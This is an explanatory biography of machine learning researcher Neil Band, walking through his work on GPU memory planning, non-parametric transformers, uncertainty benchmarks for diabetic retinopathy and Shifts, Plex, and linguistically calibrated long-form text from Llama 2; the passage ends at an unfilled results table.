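# Neil Band: from uncertainty benchmarks at Oxford to language models at Stanford

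## Education, first research and the problem of overconfident models (to 2021)

Neil Band is a machine learning researcher. Most of Band's papers are about either whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right or how a language model can learn more from a limited amount of text. Band studied at Harvard, took a research master's at the University of Oxford and moved to Stanford University in 2022 for a PhD.

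Nearly all the papers have several authors. In machine learning the first author usually did most of the work, so the table gives Band's place in each author list. The author orders come from *Neil Band*, a profile by the Oxford group OATML, and from ML Anthology's *Band, Neil*. The two 2025 preprints are listed under *Neil Band* in an index of computer science authors.

| Year | Post or work | Institution or venue | Role or place among authors |
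|---|---|---|---|
| to 2020 | Degree in computer science and economics | Harvard College | Undergraduate |
| 2020 | MemFlow | SIGMOD | Sole author |
| 2020–2022 | MSc by Research | OATML group, Oxford | Student of Yarin Gal |
| 2021 | Self-Attention Between Datapoints | NeurIPS | 2nd of 6, joint first author |
| 2021 | Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks | NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks | 1st of 9 |
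| 2021 | Shifts | NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks | 2nd of 16 |
| 2021 | Uncertainty Baselines | NeurIPS workshop | 2nd of 24 |
| 2022 | Plex | ICML workshop | 11th of 26 |
| from 2022 | PhD | Stanford University | Student of Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma |
| 2024 | Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations | ICML | 1st of 4 |
| 2025 | Synthetic Continued Pretraining | ICLR | 2nd of 5 |
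| 2025 | Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts | Preprint | Co-author |
| 2025 | Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling | Preprint | Co-author |

### Harvard, MIT and the memory cost of neural networks

Band applied to college as a humanities major but changed plans after an introductory programming class. In the second year at Harvard, Band became interested in devices that predict epileptic seizures. The most popular one, a bracelet, had a reputation for overheating and burning the skin. According to Harvard SEAS's *Rhodes Scholar digs into deep learning*, Band attributed this to the amount of computation its algorithm required and began to wonder how to make such a model more efficient.

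Band recalled in Stanford Engineering's *Neil Band* that Stratos Idreos, a Harvard professor who works on data systems, described a neural network as a kind of data structure and said that running a powerful one, like running a database, depends on managing data well. Idreos and Abdul Wasay advised the project that became Band's *MemFlow* (2020), a three-page paper at SIGMOD, a database conference.

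Training a network alternates a forward pass, in which each layer computes intermediate results, with a backward pass, which uses those results to work out how the weights should change. The graphics processors (GPUs) have to store the results between the two passes, and Band's *MemFlow* poster identifies this use of memory as the bottleneck. FlexFlow, a system from 2018, already searched for fast ways to divide a network among several GPUs, but it ignored how much memory each one had.

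MemFlow turns the network and the layout of the GPUs into a graph of tasks. A simulator runs through the graph, estimates the total time and the memory each GPU uses, and abandons any plan that exceeds a GPU's memory. A Markov chain Monte Carlo search, which is a random walk through candidate plans that favors better ones, then looks for the plan that best meets a user-defined objective based on time and memory. The poster gives an example with two GPUs that can each hold two units. A plan that ignores memory puts everything on the first GPU, which fails because it needs three units, and leaves the second unused. MemFlow's plan repeats one operation on the second GPU, which adds some computation but keeps both GPUs within their limits.

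Band compared the two systems on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with memory limits of up to 100 megabytes per GPU. MemFlow found valid and faster plans over a wide range of limits. By 2020 AlexNet was a small network and GPUs had gigabytes of memory, so this is more a proof of concept than a practical result.

Band also worked with Manolis Kellis at MIT on machine learning methods for inferring how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Band's senior thesis applied economics and AI to drug discovery, according to the Rhodes Trust's *Neil Band*, and Band told Harvard SEAS of plans to pursue that subject at Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. However, none of the five papers that OATML lists from Band's time there is about drugs.

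The records differ on two small points. The Rhodes Trust lists economics as a minor, while OATML lists a degree in both subjects. The University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's page, *Neil Band*, labels him a "Doctoral Student", but OATML lists an MSc by Research. The leaving date on the department's page, 16 September 2022, fits a two-year master's.

### Confidence, accuracy and the Bayesian remedy

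Much of Band's work at Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), Yarin Gal's research group, concerned *predictive uncertainty*, a model's estimate of how likely its own prediction is to be wrong. A classifier normally assigns a probability to each possible answer, and it can assign 99% to a wrong one. Band later told Stanford Engineering that this research aimed to give models "more humility".

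A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort $N$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

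$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

If the same model had put 60% on all ten answers, its ECE would be a perfect 0, but it would have got no more of them right. *Selective prediction*, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and passes the other cases to a person, also requires the confident answers to be right more often than the rest. In the example they aren't, so a hospital that accepted the 90% answers and sent the others to a doctor would still find errors in 40% of the answers it accepted.

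Either property can also hold in testing but not in use. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later, for example when the later scans come from a new make of camera. Accuracy often falls under shift, and if confidence doesn't fall with it, the model becomes overconfident when a user most needs a warning.

*Bayesian deep learning* is one proposed remedy. Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the network's weights, $\hat\theta$, and predicts with $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$. But many settings may fit the training data $D$ about equally well. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages their predictions:

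$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The weighting term $p(\theta \mid D)$ is large for settings that were plausible before seeing the data and that fit the data well. Suppose three settings have equal weight and give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Ordinary training might have chosen the first setting and reported 95%. Averaging all three gives 75%, because the settings disagree. This disagreement should grow on inputs unlike anything in the training data, and confidence should drop.

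Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it, often by averaging a few networks or random samples. The benchmarks Band helped to build in 2021 and 2022 test how well these approximations work on realistic tasks.

### A model that reads the whole dataset

In both kinds of training above, the data influence a prediction only through the weights, and the trained network processes one input at a time. *Self-Attention Between Datapoints* (2021) dropped that restriction. Jannik Kossen and Band shared first authorship, and their co-authors were Clare Lyle, Aidan Gomez, Tom Rainforth and Gal.

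Statisticians have long used *non-parametric* models, which refer to the training data each time they make a prediction. The simplest is k-nearest neighbors, which averages the known answers of the most similar examples. Such models follow a fixed rule for which examples count as similar and how to use them, whereas the Non-Parametric Transformer (NPT) has to learn that rule from the data.

Its input is a whole table with $n$ rows, one per datapoint, and $d$ columns, one per attribute. The value to predict is simply another column. A second table of the same shape marks which entries are hidden, and the task is to fill those in. The network turns each entry into a vector of $e$ numbers and then alternates two operations:

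- *Attention between datapoints* joins all the vectors in a row into one long vector of length $d \cdot e$ and lets every row draw on every other row.
- *Attention between attributes* works inside a single row and lets its columns draw on each other.

Both use the standard attention formula of language models, $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{h})V$. Each item has a query, a key and a value. The match between one item's query and another's key determines how much of the second item's value is added to the first. Shuffling the rows of the table changes only the order of the predictions.

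The training procedure hides random entries, both features and answers, and penalizes the network's errors in predicting them. Many training answers stay visible, so the network can learn to predict one row's answer from the answers in other rows. At test time, the network receives the training rows with their answers and the test rows without them.

To test whether the model could learn such a rule, Kossen and colleagues built a lookup task from a dataset of protein measurements. Each batch contained the original rows with the answers hidden, plus a copy of the same rows with the answers showing. A model could score almost perfectly by finding the matching row and copying its answer. On new test data, NPT's predictions had a 99.9% correlation with the right values and a typical error (root mean squared) of 0.44, compared with 3.62 for an ordinary network that saw one row at a time. The researchers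 then changed the visible answers to values that made little sense for those rows, without retraining the model, and its predictions changed accordingly.

Nearest neighbors can also solve the basic version of this task if someone specifies which rows are the copies. So the researchers made it harder by filling some columns with noise, adding 1 to every visible answer, or both. NPT's error stayed at or below 0.75. Nearest neighbors and deep kernel learning, a hybrid of a neural network and a classical non-parametric model, did about as badly as guessing. The task favors NPT by design, since a nearest-neighbor rule cannot learn to subtract 1. The result shows that NPT can learn a relation between rows, but not whether this helps on real tables.

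In a second test, on real data, the researchers scrambled all the other rows before each prediction. Error rose by 21% on the protein data and by 52% on a small dataset about yachts. It barely changed on datasets about forest cover and breast cancer, so there the network had learned to predict without the other rows, as an ordinary model does. Where it did use other rows, it needed only a few. In one batch of 2,048 protein rows, the researchers could delete 99% of the rows for about four in five test cases and keep the prediction within 10% of its original value. The rows that mattered tended to be similar to the one being predicted, which is roughly what a nearest-neighbor method assumes from the start.

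On ten standard tabular datasets, NPT was competitive with boosted decision trees, which usually perform best on this kind of data. The numbers below are average ranks among nine methods, and lower is better.

| Task | NPT | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classification (4 datasets) | 2.50 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Multi-class classification (2 datasets) | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Regression (4 datasets) | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

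NPT came first on four of the ten datasets, more than any other method. But the standard errors on these ranks are about 0.5 to 1.5, larger than most of the gaps between the top methods, and two datasets are very few for a ranking. "Competitive with boosted trees" is a fair summary, and that is a good result for a network with no features designed for tables. The ranks measure accuracy and error, not calibration.

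NPTs required a lot of computation. Every row attends to every other row, so time and memory grow with the square of the number of rows. A standard NPT filled 24 gigabytes of GPU memory at about 8,000 rows, so larger datasets had to be processed in random subsets. Training on the 45,730 protein rows took almost 12 hours, while each of the boosting methods finished in under an hour, including tuning.

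Later tabular models took up both parts of the idea, though probably not from this paper. In *TabPFN* (2022), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues also gave a transformer the training and test rows together. They trained it once, on artificial datasets, to approximate the Bayesian average directly. It could then make predictions for a new table of up to 1,000 training rows in under a second, with no further training. NPT has to be trained again for every dataset, which may be the more important difference in practice. This first TabPFN attended only between rows. Its successor, presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), alternates attention between the columns of a row and the rows of a column. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the design most such models share.

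There is little evidence of direct descent. Grabocka (2026), in *FTFM*, traces the alternating pattern to work by Lorch and colleagues in 2022 on inferring causes from data, and that history omits NPT, which appeared a year earlier. The models also differ technically, since NPT compares whole rows with each other, while the 2025 TabPFN compares cells one column at a time. NPT was not the first network to attend along two axes either, as Kossen and colleagues themselves cite earlier ones for images and protein sequences. *MultiTab* (2025) describes another tabular model, SAINT, that attends across both features and samples.

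Memory is still the main limit on how many rows these models can process. TabPFN-3, from 2026, handles a million training rows. According to Grabocka, it compresses each row into a single embedding and routes part of its attention through a small set of learned points, so that part scales linearly with the number of rows instead of quadratically. In 2021, Kossen and colleagues had suggested using learned representative points to scale NPT.

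## Uncertainty benchmarks at Oxford and with Google (2021 to 2022)

Band's four benchmark papers at Oxford all argue that researchers were testing new ways to estimate a network's uncertainty on small, unrealistic problems, often against older methods that nobody had tuned properly.

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) had already made this case at OATML in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. The field's main test at the time was UCI, a collection of small tables with 4 to 16 inputs per datapoint. In one ranking based on UCI, *mean-field variational inference*, which learns an average and a spread for every weight, did much better than *Monte Carlo dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network and averages the resulting predictions. Filos and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout did better on photographs of retinas.

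In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) added that when researchers re-examine published methods, they often find that a simpler one works best and that the original comparisons were flawed or had not tuned it enough.

### The retina benchmark

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger and harder version of the retina test. Band and Tim Rudner, another student in the group, contributed equally, and four of the nine authors worked at Google Research. They first presented the benchmark at NeurIPS in 2021. The numbers below come from the 2022 revision.

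Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A specialist grades each retina photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). The model only has to predict whether the grade is 2 or higher, the point at which international guidelines call for referral to an ophthalmologist.

The images come from two public datasets, EyePACS from the United States and APTOS from India. The Indian clinics had different patients and different cameras, and their images are noisier. Band and colleagues built two distribution shifts from them:

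- In *Country Shift*, models train on 35,126 American images. The test sets are 42,670 other American images and 2,929 Indian ones.
- In *Severity Shift*, models train on 33,545 American images with grades 0 to 2. The shifted test set has 3,524 images with grades 3 and 4, which the models have never seen.

The benchmark compares an ordinary network with five approximate Bayesian methods. The first two are Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference. The third is a "radial" variant of mean-field variational inference that changes how the weights are sampled during training. The fourth, the rank-1 method, randomizes only a small part of the weights. The fifth, function-space variational inference, works with a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. Band and colleagues also tested an ensemble of three networks for each of the six, for a total of twelve entries.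 Every entry used the ResNet-50 architecture, and the researchers tried at least 32 settings per method and task.

Uncertainty here means the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the averaged prediction, which is highest when the average is 50%. It splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

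The aleatoric part is how uncertain the individual predictions are on average, for example because the image is blurry. The epistemic part is how much the predictions differ from one another. In the earlier example, the three weight settings gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for a diagnosis. Their average, 0.75, has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The average entropy of the three separate predictions is 0.575 bits, so the epistemic part is the remaining 0.236 bits. A single ordinary network makes only one prediction for each image, so its epistemic part is always zero.

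The test is selective prediction, in which a doctor takes the images the model is least certain about and the model is scored on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the score should rise as the doctor takes a larger share.

Band and colleagues used two scores, accuracy and AUC. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random diseased eye a higher probability of disease than a random healthy one, so guessing gets 50%. Accuracy alone can be misleading because only about 19% of the American test images count as positive. A model that called every eye healthy would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the radial method.

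### Referral worked in one country and not the other

The table gives Country Shift scores for eight of the twelve entries, first with no referral and then after referring the least certain 70% of cases.

| Method | Accuracy, US (%) | Accuracy, India (%) | AUC, India (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 → 96.5 | 86.2 → 85.4 | 92.2 → 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 → 98.1 | 86.8 → 88.2 | 94.0 → 65.3 |
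| Mean-field | 85.7 → 95.9 | 84.1 → 92.7 | 91.4 → 93.0 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 90.3 → 97.9 | 87.5 → 90.1 | 94.2 → 67.4 |
| Ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout | 91.6 → 98.4 | 87.6 → 87.7 | 94.1 → 62.3 |
| Ensemble, mean-field | 87.8 → 96.7 | 87.0 → 94.0 | 93.2 → 94.2 |
| Ensemble, function-space | 90.6 → 97.8 | 88.9 → 89.8 | 94.6 → 74.1 |
| Ensemble, rank-1 | 89.3 → 97.6 | 88.3 → 93.8 | 94.1 → 92.4 |

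On the American images, referral helped every method, and the Monte Carlo dropout ensemble performed best throughout. On the Indian images, the same ensemble gained 0.1 points from referring 70% of the patients, about as much as it would have gained from referring patients at random. Among the 30% of cases where the ensemble's uncertainty was lowest, more than one diagnosis in ten was wrong.

No method performed best in every setting. On the Indian images, the function-space ensemble was the most accurate without referral and the mean-field ensemble was the best after referral, although mean-field inference was among the weaker methods on the American images.

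Band and colleagues concluded that for most methods the uncertainty estimates on Indian images were "no better than random referral". This conclusion relies on AUC, which fell steeply. It fits the Monte Carlo dropout ensemble but seems too harsh on several other methods, whose accuracy rose by two points or more, though these gains are small for so many referrals.

The usual check would have missed the problem, because before any referral, all twelve entries had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones. Nearly all also met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian images, while only the dropout methods met it on the American ones. A hospital that looked only at these figures could have concluded that the model worked well abroad and could safely decide which patients needed a doctor.

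Under the Bayesian argument, a model should also become less certain on unfamiliar inputs, but ten of the twelve entries were usually more certain on an Indian image than on an American one. The ranking changed again when the methods were compared on calibration. On the Indian images, a single mean-field network had an ECE of 0.13, worse than the 0.09 of Monte Carlo dropout, but it was much better at choosing which cases to refer.

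Results on Severity Shift were better, at least for Monte Carlo dropout. Every image in the shifted set shows disease, so accuracy is the share of severe cases that the model catches. Monte Carlo dropout caught 86.4% without referral, and 99.5% of the remaining cases once half were referred to doctors. The ordinary network caught 74.4% and 93.2%, and an ensemble of three such networks did no better. Missing a quarter of the severe cases is poor for a screening tool, even if referral later catches many of them. The other four Bayesian methods all caught fewer severe cases than the ordinary network before referral, and the radial one caught barely half.

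One fairly easy fix improved both accuracy and referral on the Indian test set. The researchers used 733 Indian images they had set aside, alongside American images, to choose each method's settings, but they never trained the models on those 733 images.

Band and colleagues extended the 2019 benchmark with Severity Shift, more methods and a network with about ten times as many parameters. In 2019, the Monte Carlo dropout ensemble had been the best method on Indian images too, and referring half the cases raised its AUC from 77.2% to 82.3%. That conclusion did not hold in the new version, where the same step lowered the AUC from 94.1% to 86.8%. A ranking that can change this much between two versions of one benchmark is weak evidence about which method a hospital should use.

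### A shared library with Google

The code for the retina benchmark is part of Uncertainty Baselines, a library that OATML and Google built together. The two groups had held a joint workshop on reliable machine learning in November 2020, according to OATML. Of the 26 authors on the library's preprint, 17 were in Google Research's Brain team and six, including Band, were at OATML. Zachary Nado is the first author and Dustin Tran the last. The Google group also included Jasper Snoek, Kevin Murphy and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. Lakshminarayanan's 2017 paper introduced the deep ensemble, the standard method of averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks.

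The first release contained 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and 9 tasks. The tasks ranged from classifying images in standard collections to detecting toxic comments and working out what a chatbot user wants. Each baseline is a complete script that trains and evaluates one method on one task. A researcher with a new idea can copy the closest script, which already has tuned settings, and change only the relevant part. Nado and colleagues also released trained models and logs, because repeating the training can be too expensive for a small group.

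Uncertainty Baselines is better understood as infrastructure than as a set of findings. The paper includes almost no rankings. Its main chart shows results for eight methods on ImageNet, a large image collection, but omits the legend so that readers won't compare them.

### Shifts: weather, translation and traffic

Most of the tasks above are still classification, and many use images. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, wanted other kinds of data, taken from services that people actually use. Andrey Malinin of the Russian technology company Yandex led the project, with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. It has three parts:

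- **Weather.** The data are 10 million rows of measurements and forecasts from Yandex's weather service. Models train on tropical, dry and mild climates and then predict temperature and precipitation in snowy and polar ones, later in the year.
- **Translation.** Models learn to translate English into Russian from mostly formal text, such as news and parliamentary records. The shifted test consists of Reddit comments with slang, profanity and missing punctuation.
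- **Vehicle motion.** Yandex's self-driving cars recorded 600,000 ten-second scenes. From the first five seconds, a model predicts where nearby vehicles will go in the next five. It trains on Moscow without rain or snow, and the shifted test uses Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

All the baseline models did worse on shifted data. For the ensembles, the typical temperature error rose from 1.52 to 2.37 degrees Celsius, and the BLEU translation score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.1 to 21.5.

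Malinin and colleagues objected to the habit of testing robustness and uncertainty separately. A common test of uncertainty measures how well a model distinguishes shifted data from familiar data. But a model may handle some shifted inputs well, and its uncertainty on those inputs should be low. Users need uncertainty to be high where the model makes errors.

Their score therefore combines the two. They start with the model's average error, replace the predictions with the right answers one at a time, most uncertain first, and measure the area under the resulting curve of average error. A lower score is better. Suppose four predictions have errors of 6, 2, 1 and 1, for an average of 2.5. If the model is most uncertain about the largest error and ranks the rest correctly, the first replacement cuts the average to 1, and the area is 0.75. If it ranks them in reverse order, the first replacement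 only cuts the average to 2.25, and the area is 1.75.

Anyone using the benchmark needs to look at the overall error as well as the combined score, because the combined score alone doesn't always show whether the predictions or the uncertainty estimates improved. Halving every error in the badly ranked example gives an area of 0.875, close to the well-ranked model's score, without improving the ranking. In the motion task, one type of ensemble had a larger overall error than another (65.2 against 56.7) but a better combined score (10.6 against 15.2), because its uncertainty was more informative.

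Ensembles beat single models in weather and translation, but in the motion task one type of model got a slightly worse combined score as an ensemble of five than on its own. The weather results also support the objection to the old test, because measures of disagreement within the ensemble were best at spotting shifted data, while total uncertainty was better at finding errors.

A public competition at NeurIPS 2021 used the same data. Yandex Research's *Terms & Conditions* required entrants to beat the organizers' baseline to win a prize. Ivan Bondarenko won the weather track and Alexei Postnikov the motion track. Nobody won the translation track because no entry beat the baseline, according to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*. That baseline was an ensemble of three standard translation models, so the result suggests the problem was hard in 2021.

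OATML names Band, with Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, among the leaders of its work on two NeurIPS competitions, the Shifts Challenge and one on approximate Bayesian inference, and on that year's Bayesian Deep Learning workshop. Yandex Research's team page for Shifts lists Band under the baselines for vehicle motion and labels others "Organizer", so Band's part in the challenge was probably mostly technical. In August 2021 Band, Malinin, Panagiotis Tigas and Gal predicted on OATML's blog that Shifts would become the standard large-scale test of uncertainty and robustness. An extension, *Shifts 2.0* (2022), followed within a year.

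### Plex and the move to pretrained models

By 2022, researchers were increasingly starting with a large *pretrained* model, one already trained on a huge general dataset, and adapting it to their task. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked whether such models are reliable. Google led the project, and Band was one of 26 authors.

They define reliability as working consistently across real-world settings. A reliable model should represent its own uncertainty, generalize to new conditions and adapt to new data from few examples, all without special adjustments for each task. The last condition is the most demanding, because researchers had usually built a separate method for each problem, sometimes with worse performance on others.

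The evaluation covers 10 types of task across 40 datasets. Four concern uncertainty: calibration, selective prediction, recognizing inputs that belong to no known class, and matching the disagreement among human labelers. Three test generalization on familiar data, changed inputs and rare subgroups. The other three test adaptation, including whether a model can choose which examples people should label next.

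Plex stands for "pretrained large model extensions". ViT-Plex starts from a Vision Transformer, which processes images, and T5-Plex from the language model T5. Both add two things:

- *BatchEnsemble* imitates an ensemble cheaply. The members share most of their weights, and each has only a small set of its own, so the extra computation is minor.
- A new final layer handles uncertainty. In T5-Plex it is a Gaussian process layer, which becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. In ViT-Plex it is a layer that estimates how noisy the labels are for each input.

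Plex set records on many of the 40 datasets and had the best average rank among the variants tested, over 139 measurements for vision and 54 for language. Those records are now outdated, since the largest version had about 880 million parameters. The more interesting finding is that larger models were more reliable overall, and that one larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones for about the same computation. This weakens the case for ordinary ensembles, though not for ones that add little computation, like BatchEnsemble.

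How well a vision model fit its pretraining images also correlated very strongly with its overall reliability (0.98 in absolute value), but less strongly with its performance on the uncertainty tasks alone (0.76). Improving a model therefore does not guarantee an equal improvement in its calibration, which leaves some room for methods that target uncertainty directly.

Band led the experiments on the retina benchmark, where Plex had mixed results. On American images, the best Plex model reached 90.0% accuracy, below the 91.6% of the older Monte Carlo dropout ensemble trained from scratch on retina scans. Tran and colleagues suggest that retina scans may look too different from the web images used in pretraining.

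On Indian images, Plex was about as accurate as the function-space ensemble, with 88.8% against the ensemble's 88.9% in the 2022 revision of Band's benchmark. Plex had originally been compared with the method that did best on American images, which scored 87.6% on the Indian ones. Plex's probabilities were clearly better than the function-space ensemble's. Its log-likelihood loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 0.45, compared with 0.58 for the ensemble.

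Pretraining and the Plex extensions had improved the predictions, but a clinic still could not rely on the models to choose which patients a doctor should see. On the Indian images, none of the pretrained models became steadily more accurate as it rejected more of its least certain cases. Beyond a certain point, they were too confident about their mistakes and not confident enough about their correct answers.

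## The move to Stanford and calibrated confidence in long texts (2022 to 2024)

Band began a PhD in computer science at Stanford in autumn 2022, with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma as advisers. A Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and a Quad Fellowship helped pay for it. The Quad Fellowship supports science and engineering students from the United States, Australia, India and Japan. Band was one of the first 100 Quad Fellows, who each received $50,000, according to Stanford University's *Seven Stanford grad students among inaugural Quad Fellows* (2023).

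Band told Stanford University of a plan to make AI systems reliable in safety-critical settings such as health care. This continued the Oxford work with different models. In the Stanford Engineering profile, Band described trying to understand large language models like ChatGPT and hoped to use their existing common sense and reasoning to make them less overconfident. The remark about giving models "more humility" summarized this aim.

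### Many claims and one reader

An image classifier in the Oxford benchmarks gave one probability for one diagnosis, so its confidence was easy to compare with its accuracy. A paragraph about a disease may contain a dozen claims, some well founded and some close to guesses, so it isn't right or wrong as a whole and no single confidence applies to it. The probability that a language model assigns to the paragraph's exact wording doesn't help much, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

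In 2022, Sabrina Mielke and colleagues defined *linguistic calibration* for replies that make a single claim as a match between the confidence expressed in words and the chance that the claim is right. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to long texts by measuring the calibration of the person who reads them. Band was first author and wrote the paper with fellow Stanford student Xuechen Li and with Ma and Hashimoto.

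Their definition follows a user through three steps:

1. The user gives the model an open-ended request $q$, and the model writes a text $z$.
2. Later the user faces a related question $x$, whose right answer is $y$.
3. The user draws on the text to assign probabilities to the possible answers. This forecast is $f(x, z)$, and the function $f$ is the *reader*.

The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. The experiments measure a fairly weak version of this, which looks only at the reader's top answer. Whenever that answer gets probability $\beta$, it should be right a fraction $\beta$ of the time:

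$$\Pr\Big(Y = \arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\Big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y = \beta\Big) = \beta$$

For example, the researchers asked their trained model for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. It gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. A reader who wants to know which book it is can copy these numbers and ignore the rest of the paragraph, though the rest may matter for another question.

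Under this definition, calibration depends on the reader as well as the model. If one person takes "likely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, a text full of "likely" can't be calibrated for both.

Calibrated forecasts are useful because they support decisions. Suppose a doctor receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.3 for saying "I don't know". At 60% confidence, answering has an expected penalty of 0.4, so the doctor should decline, but at 80% it falls to 0.2 and the doctor should answer. The break-even point is 70%. Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the forecasts are calibrated, no other confidence threshold does better on average. The doctor can also calculate the average penalty in advance, without knowing any of the right answers.

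### A reward for accurate probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* is a score for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Band and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that the reader gives to the right answer:

$$R(f(x,z), y) = \log f(x,z)_y$$

Suppose a patient has Condition A with probability 0.6 and Condition B with probability 0.4. The expected scores for two possible forecasts are:

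$$\text{60\% on A:}\quad 0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.67$$

$$\text{90\% on A:}\quad 0.6 \ln 0.9 + 0.4 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.98$$

The overconfident forecast scores slightly higher when the patient has A and much lower when the patient has B. Excessive caution also lowers the score, since a 50/50 forecast gets −0.69.

Unlike ECE, this score improves with knowledge as well as calibration. If better evidence split the patients into groups with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an accurate forecast would score −0.33 on average. A model therefore can't get the best score just by giving cautious probabilities.

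The mathematical guarantee, however, applies only when the score reaches its maximum. A trivia question has one right answer, so a model would have to put 100% on the right answer every time to reach the maximum, which a small model can't do. Band and colleagues acknowledge that a proper score doesn't guarantee the weaker kinds of calibration near its maximum. They rely on experience with ordinary classifiers, where training on the log score usually produces approximate calibration. Experiments have to show whether this also holds for paragraphs.

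### Teaching Llama 2 to state its confidence

The researchers started from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers. They used Anthropic's Claude 2 to turn each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic, then trained the Llama model in two stages.

**Summary distillation** was the first step in teaching the model to express confidence. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs. Claude merged them into one and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight contained it, so a claim in six of them would get about 75%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries to write such a paragraph in one attempt. Frequency is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a mistake that Llama repeats in all eight paragraphs will look certain.

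**Decision-based reinforcement learning** then adjusted the stated confidence using the right answers. This required a reader that could score a very large number of paragraphs, and people or Claude would have been too expensive. The researchers therefore trained a cheaper *surrogate reader* to imitate Claude's forecasts. It has two parts:

- *ExtractAnswers*, a model with three billion parameters, lists every answer that the paragraph offers to the question.
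- *ForecastProbs*, which started as a copy of the fine-tuned Llama, gives each of those answers a probability. Answers that are not on the list get zero.

ForecastProbs rates each answer separately, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. Without a correction, Llama could raise its reward by writing paragraphs that lead the surrogate to give every answer a high probability. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty of $\lambda\,|1 - \text{sum of the probabilities}|$, with $\lambda = 5$. Raising all the probabilities by 1% adds about 0.01 to the log score and 0.01$\lambda$ to the penalty, so any $\lambda$ above 1 removes the incentive.

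In each round, Llama wrote paragraphs, the surrogate used them to answer the original questions, and the log score of the right answers became the reward. The PPO algorithm then changed Llama's weights to make high-scoring paragraphs more likely. A second penalty kept the model close to its fine-tuned version, to limit how far it could exploit quirks of the surrogate. The researchers ran 1,500 rounds of 512 paragraphs each.

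A right answer given zero probability would score minus infinity, so they set a floor of 0.0001 on the probability, which scores about −9.2. A paragraph that gives the right answer even a 10% chance scores −2.3. This difference strongly encourages the model to mention plausible alternatives. One test question was what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. A version of Llama trained only for factual accuracy wrote, without any qualification, that it was the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model gave 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. Its forecast is a bit muddled, because the first and third options overlap, but it includes the correct answer, the silencer.

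The reward has an important limitation: it checks each paragraph against only one question. The model gets no direct feedback on its other claims.

### How well it worked

The main baseline was the accuracy-trained version of Llama. The researchers trained it on the same questions by reinforcement learning but rewarded it for correct answers, and it stated no confidence. For the summary-prompting entries, they showed a model eight example summaries without training it on them. In the table, the reader is Claude.

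| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | Jeopardy ECE | SciQ ECE | BioASQ ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
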